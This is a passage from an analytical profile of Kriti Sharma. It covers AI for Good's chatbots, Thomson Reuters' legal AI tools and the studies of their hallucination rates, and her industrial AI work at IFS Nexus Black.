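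The study was not independent. AI for Good's own data scientists analysed the sample of 15,000 messages behind many of the study's observations, and its authors included Alice Piterova, AI for Good's managing director, and representatives of the Population Foundation. They disclosed these ties and several faults in the product. They did not survey users, measure what anyone learned or report how often the software misunderstood a question, so they had little evidence for their statement that it worked "effectively". *Chatbots to Improve Sexual and Reproductive Health*, a review of the field, also found very little evidence on whether such chatbots improve health. It noted that people found them useful for anonymous information but unsuitable where they needed empathy.

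### FutureMakers

AI for Good also ran FutureMakers, a programme with Sage Foundation that taught 13- to 17-year-olds to build AI tools. Sharma told Chatham House that teenagers were put off technology careers because they felt they weren't clever enough, did not know where to start, or wanted more creative work. One girl built a camera app that described the surroundings aloud to her visually impaired grandmother. Sharma said that nine times out of ten the students chose projects with a social purpose, though she did not say how many took part or what they did afterwards. The programme moved online during the pandemic.

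### What remained by 2026

rAInbow has probably closed. In 2021 its team was seeking money for a British version that would reach 300,000 women in three years, 15 times as many people as it had reached in South Africa, and was developing partnerships with the charity SafeLives and the survivors' project Chayn. That version does not appear to have launched. Civic Tech Field Guide's *rAInbow*, a directory entry last updated in March 2026, still lists the chatbot as active, but it links to a 2022 archive copy of the website and repeats an old count of 300,000 conversations. AI for Good itself looks dormant, since the latest dates on its own staff page are from the summer of 2021.

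SnehAI has lasted longer, under the Population Foundation of India. The foundation's *SnehAI Aapki Dost* describes a service on Messenger and WhatsApp, with a voice version on the web and new material on digital safety. According to WeProtect, that material covers the sexual exploitation of children online. The foundation's fundraising page, *From Chat to Change*, reports more than 320,000 users and 13 million messages since the launch. If the counts are comparable, well over half of those messages date from the five months in 2020 that Wang and colleagues studied.

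AI for Good's stated mission was to help 100 million people. The two chatbots have had a combined total of about 340,000 reported users, or about 0.3% of that goal. This total includes anyone who opened a chat and left.

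## Legal technology at Thomson Reuters and industrial AI at IFS, 2021 to 2026

Sharma went back to running products full-time when she left Sage for GfK in November 2019. GfK, then owned by the private equity firm KKR, sold data about consumers and markets. Its profile of her lists her as a vice-president of product in charge of AI products and platforms. Rightmove, whose board she later joined, credits her with leading GfK's shift to selling subscription software that helps clients make decisions. Rightmove was introducing her to shareholders as a new director, so its account is probably flattering, and it names no product or sales figure.

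### The job at Thomson Reuters

In October 2021 Sharma became chief product officer for legal technology at Thomson Reuters. Its legal products include Westlaw, a database of cases and statutes; Practical Law, a library of guides and templates written by lawyers; and HighQ, a platform where law firms and their clients share documents and manage contracts. Ambrogi, a legal journalist who interviewed her in 2022, wrote that the company's legal products covered virtually every aspect of law practice.

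Her title suggests she was responsible for all of this, but the Thomson Reuters blog links her most clearly with HighQ, whose 2021 progress she summarized that December. The blog also tags her in articles about ThoughtTrace, a contract-analysis business that the company agreed to buy in March 2022 and later renamed Document Intelligence. Westlaw had its own head of product management, Mike Dahn.

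Two of Sharma's colleagues had similar titles. David Wong, whose job was broader than hers, was chief product officer of the whole company, which also sells tax software and owns the Reuters news agency. Jake Heller, whose job was narrower, ran product for CoCounsel, the AI assistant for lawyers that Thomson Reuters acquired with Casetext, the legal start-up he co-founded.

### The turn to generative AI

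In 2023 Sharma helped explain Thomson Reuters' generative AI plans in public. She told Attorney at Law Magazine (*Thomson Reuters CLPO Kriti Sharma on the Future of Legal AI*) that the company planned to build, partner and buy. It would spend more than $100 million a year on putting AI into its own products, starting with five, including Westlaw, Practical Law and a tax research service. It would work with Microsoft so that lawyers could draft contracts in Word with Practical Law material beside them. It would also buy Casetext, though regulators had not yet approved the deal when she spoke. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford-led study, put the price at $650 million.

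Thomson Reuters soon released two research tools, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in November 2023 and Ask Practical Law AI in January 2024. A company spokesperson told Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters* (2024) that the Westlaw tool drew on Casetext's innovations and that engineers from the two companies now worked as one group. In 2024 Thomson Reuters announced CoCounsel 2.0, which combined several leading language models (software that writes text in reply to a request). Sharma's recorded part in that launch was a discussion with Wong and Heller. None of these accounts credits her with choosing Casetext or designing CoCounsel, and it would be hard to credit any one executive because the engineering teams had merged.

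### Her case for grounded assistants

Sharma wanted AI to extend lawyers' skills rather than automate their jobs. In *Legal tech*, a sponsored interview published by Legal Business in 2023, she said that people would be replaced at work by others who knew how to use AI, not by AI itself. She wanted lawyers to be able to use AI inside Word, Teams and email, much as people had used Pegg inside Messenger. She also applied the idea of botness to law, arguing that firms must tell consumers when their advice comes from a machine. She saw a "huge untapped market for justice" among people who can't afford a lawyer, the kind of people she had tried to reach through AI for Good UK.

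She also said on the podcast The Geek in Review, according to its summary, that grounding AI in proven legal content reduces hallucinations and gives answers that lawyers can use with confidence. The case for augmentation depends on this reliability, because an AI assistant saves time only if checking its answer is quicker than finding the answer. As in her 80/20 example, automation could leave lawyers with only the hard part of the job, and much of that would be checking.

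Without grounding, a language model answers from patterns it picked up in training and can produce a convincing case that never existed. That is how a New York lawyer came to cite fictitious cases from ChatGPT in 2023. Grounding gives the model documents to work from. One of the questions that Magesh and colleagues used was whether, in the Sixth Circuit (a federal appeals region covering four states), disability law requires employers to accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. A typical system would handle it like this:

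1. The software turns the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It compares those numbers with the numbers for passages in a legal database and retrieves the closest matches, here passages about disability and travel to work.
3. It filters the matches, ideally keeping rulings that bind courts in the Sixth Circuit and dropping any that a later court has overruled.
4. It passes the question and the remaining text to the language model, with an instruction to answer from that text.
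5. The model writes an answer with links to the cases, and the lawyer opens them to check.

Thomson Reuters has published little about Westlaw's version, so its details may differ. Wherever the method is used, it can produce a wrong answer whose links all work. A ruling from another region may match the wording of the question better than the ruling that binds the court. Or the software may find the right case, but the model may then present one side's argument as the court's decision.

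### The Stanford test

Thomson Reuters executives had gone further than Sharma. One said in February 2024 that grounding cut hallucinations in the Westlaw tool "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues wanted to test such claims, but the company refused three requests for access to the tool, so they tested Ask Practical Law AI instead. When they published their results in May, a spokesperson objected in Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for the work they had tested it on, and that the Westlaw tool was "the right tool for this work". Others also criticised the omission of the Westlaw tool, according to LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024). The company then gave access, and Magesh and colleagues found that the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law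 AI.

Of the 202 questions, 80 were general legal research, including bar exam questions, and 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The team registered the questions in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made the tools look bad, and scored every answer by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it included a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. An additional scorer separately scored a sample of 48 answers and agreed with the original scores 85 per cent of the time.

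| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column is calculated from the others. It matters because a false answer is harder for a lawyer to notice than a missing one. OpenAI's GPT-4, which the team tested without any legal database, hallucinated more often overall than these three products. But much of the two Thomson Reuters tools' advantage came from answering fewer questions, and the answers they did give were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

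Westlaw's poor result is partly due to the length of its answers. They averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and one error was enough to fail an answer. If every word carried the same risk of error, answers as long as Westlaw's would have raised the Lexis+ AI error rate from 17 per cent to about 26 per cent, closing roughly half of the gap between the two.

The errors were serious. Westlaw's tool gave the researchers the opposite of the Supreme Court's actual decision in *Robers v. United States*. Another answer described Nebraska's highest court reversing the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which a state court cannot do. The tool also sometimes gave a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, so the user had no citation to check.

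Dahn, not Sharma, wrote the reply for Thomson Reuters. He said the tool was about 90 per cent accurate in internal tests on hundreds of real research questions, each graded by two lawyers. He suggested the study had used types of question that customers rarely or never ask. He also pointed to a notice on the tool's home page warning of inaccuracies, and said users could typically spot a wrong answer quickly with Westlaw's other features.

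His point about question types doesn't explain the gap, though it is reasonable in principle, since few lawyers need to ask who wrote an opinion. Across the products, accuracy was highest on the false-premise questions, the oddest group, and lower on the kinds of question lawyers ask in practice. Dahn published no questions or answers with the 90 per cent figure, so outsiders can't check it.

The two sides also disagreed about terminology. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024), Dahn preferred "errors" to "hallucinations" because people often use the latter only for outright fabrication. Grounding works quite well at preventing fabricated cases, but citing a real case that contradicts the lawyer's claim is no more acceptable to a court. On the 2024 evidence, Sharma was right that grounding reduces hallucinations, but much too optimistic about whether lawyers could use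 the answers with confidence.

### Evaluations since 2024

The Stanford figures describe products from spring 2024, and results from later tests are mixed. In Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), three specialist legal tools and ChatGPT answered 200 US research questions, and lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing their source. All four products were about 80 per cent accurate. Their overall scores, which also covered citations and presentation, ranged from 74 to 78 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for lawyers working without generative AI.

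ChatGPT could search the web, so it also used retrieved documents. It matched the specialist tools on accuracy but scored six points lower on source quality. This supports a modest version of Sharma's argument, that a good legal library improves an answer's citations more than its accuracy.

Thomson Reuters was not in that test. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing. CoCounsel had taken part in an earlier Vals AI report in February 2025, but LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that it was tested on other tasks, such as summarising documents. Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication, so its published results may look better than the market as a whole.

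*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested a different Westlaw tool, which surveys the law of all 50 states at once, on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance. It answered 58 per cent correctly, when answering "yes" to everything would have scored 50 per cent. LexisNexis's equivalent scored 64 per cent. A research system that some of the same team had helped to build scored 83 per cent, or 92 per cent after they corrected mistakes in the government's answer key. They did not make the same full correction for the commercial tools, but in a sample of 47 apparent false positives from Westlaw, only five proved to be right. The Westlaw tool limited questions to 300 characters, too few to define the legal terms properly. All the systems searched real statutes, so the differences came from how well each one searched and read them.

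Grounding also fails if the right case never reaches the model. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) asked six language models which of several statements described a case that a court had cited. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, the right statement was missing, so the correct answer was "none of these". On those questions, the models still chose a statement 38 to 86 per cent of the time. Most of the models tested were cheap and on low reasoning settings, and the best models may make this mistake less often.

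Demir also cites a public tracker that by October 2026 listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from that year. In 933, someone had cited a real authority for something it did not support, an error that working links don't prevent. The tracker can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without such errors. Also in October 2026, a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. The author had skipped the checking requested of users in Dahn's warning notice.

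### Rightmove and the move to IFS

Sharma joined the board of the property website Rightmove as a non-executive director on 25 July 2023, while still at Thomson Reuters. In this role she helps supervise the management but doesn't run any part of the business. She joined the board's audit, nomination and corporate responsibility committees. The chair, Andrew Fisher, said she had experience helping organisations adapt to new technology.

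On 8 July 2025, IFS (2025) announced that Sharma was leaving Thomson Reuters to become chief executive of Nexus Black, a unit it had launched earlier that year. IFS sells software to companies that run factories, power grids and aircraft fleets. Nick Vandivere, another Thomson Reuters executive, joined her as chief innovation officer. Their task was to build "agentic" AI, which carries out a series of steps towards a goal rather than only answering a question.

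She probably still holds both posts in December 2026, though the evidence for IFS is more recent. *AI will infiltrate the industrial workforce in 2026* (Sharma, 2026), published in Fortune that January, gives her Nexus Black title, as does an undated IFS leadership page. The latest dated source for her Rightmove seat is the IFS announcement of July 2025. Her Fortune biography omits the seat, as short biographies often do. British non-executive directors usually serve three-year terms, so hers would have come up for renewal in July 2026.

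### Resolve

Nexus Black's main product is Resolve, an assistant that helps engineers find and repair faults. It runs on Claude, a language model from Anthropic that can interpret images as well as text. Based on the description in Anthropic's *IFS Nexus Black builds industrial AI with Claude*, if a pump in a distillery began to vibrate, Resolve could detect the change from the pump's sensors, locate the pump on the plant's drawings and compare the reading with past inspections. An engineer could then send a photo or video, and Resolve would suggest a cause and a repair. It can also help order the parts.

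Industrial AI is also grounded in source material, but in drawings and sensor readings rather than court rulings. A wrong answer may be easier to notice than in law, because people can see whether the pump runs properly afterwards, but it could also injure someone. Sharma told Anthropic that without a safety-first approach in these industries, "lives are put at risk".

The published benefits are company figures. Anthropic reports that customers fix faults 25 per cent faster, but doesn't say how the figure was measured. The whisky and gin maker William Grant & Sons, where 38 per cent of repairs had been reactive, estimates that Resolve will save it £8.4 million a year at one Scottish site once the system is in normal use. Techzine reported this forecast as a saving already made, and in dollars. Sharma told the energy magazine OGN that utilities had found tens of millions of dollars' worth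 of excess stock, but finding it doesn't recover the money spent on it.

She also told OGN that Nexus Black delivers in "exactly three weeks". She said this means a working solution to one valuable problem, not a system for every employee, and that the customer must supply its data. The speed is possible partly because her unit adapts existing models instead of developing its own. Christian Pedersen, IFS's chief product officer, told Techzine that IFS develops private models for particular industries with technology from partners such as Anthropic. The two accounts are consistent if these private models are adaptations of the partners' models.

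### Training the next industrial workers

In a Fortune article, Sharma argues that companies should use AI to train new industrial workers, not to replace them. Experienced technicians may know the quirks of a 60-year-old machine or how to diagnose a motor by its sound, but they rarely write this down. She wants AI systems to record this knowledge as technicians retire and pass it on. She warns against training people to use AI without understanding the equipment, and wants humans to keep making the decisions.

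She estimates, without giving a source or calculation, that there are "1-2 years left" to capture this knowledge. She says that retirements will open at least 3.8 million jobs, though she does not state over what period, and that a few people often hold much of a company's expertise. These facts show a real problem, but they do not establish that it must be solved within two years. If half of an industry's experts retired at an even rate over ten years, only a tenth of the experts would leave in the first two. Her estimate could easily be right for a single plant that relies on one 64-year-old engineer. Her company also sells the remedy, which is a reason to want better evidence for the urgency.

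It is also uncertain whether such tools train people. Sharma expects AI to speed up skills training tenfold, again without giving a source. She cites a 16 per cent rise in enrolment on vocational programmes as evidence that AI is reshaping manual work, but students may have enrolled for other reasons. A new technician who always gets the diagnosis from Resolve may repair more machines in the first year but learn less about them. A company could test this by asking technicians trained with Resolve and technicians trained without it to diagnose the same faults without the software.
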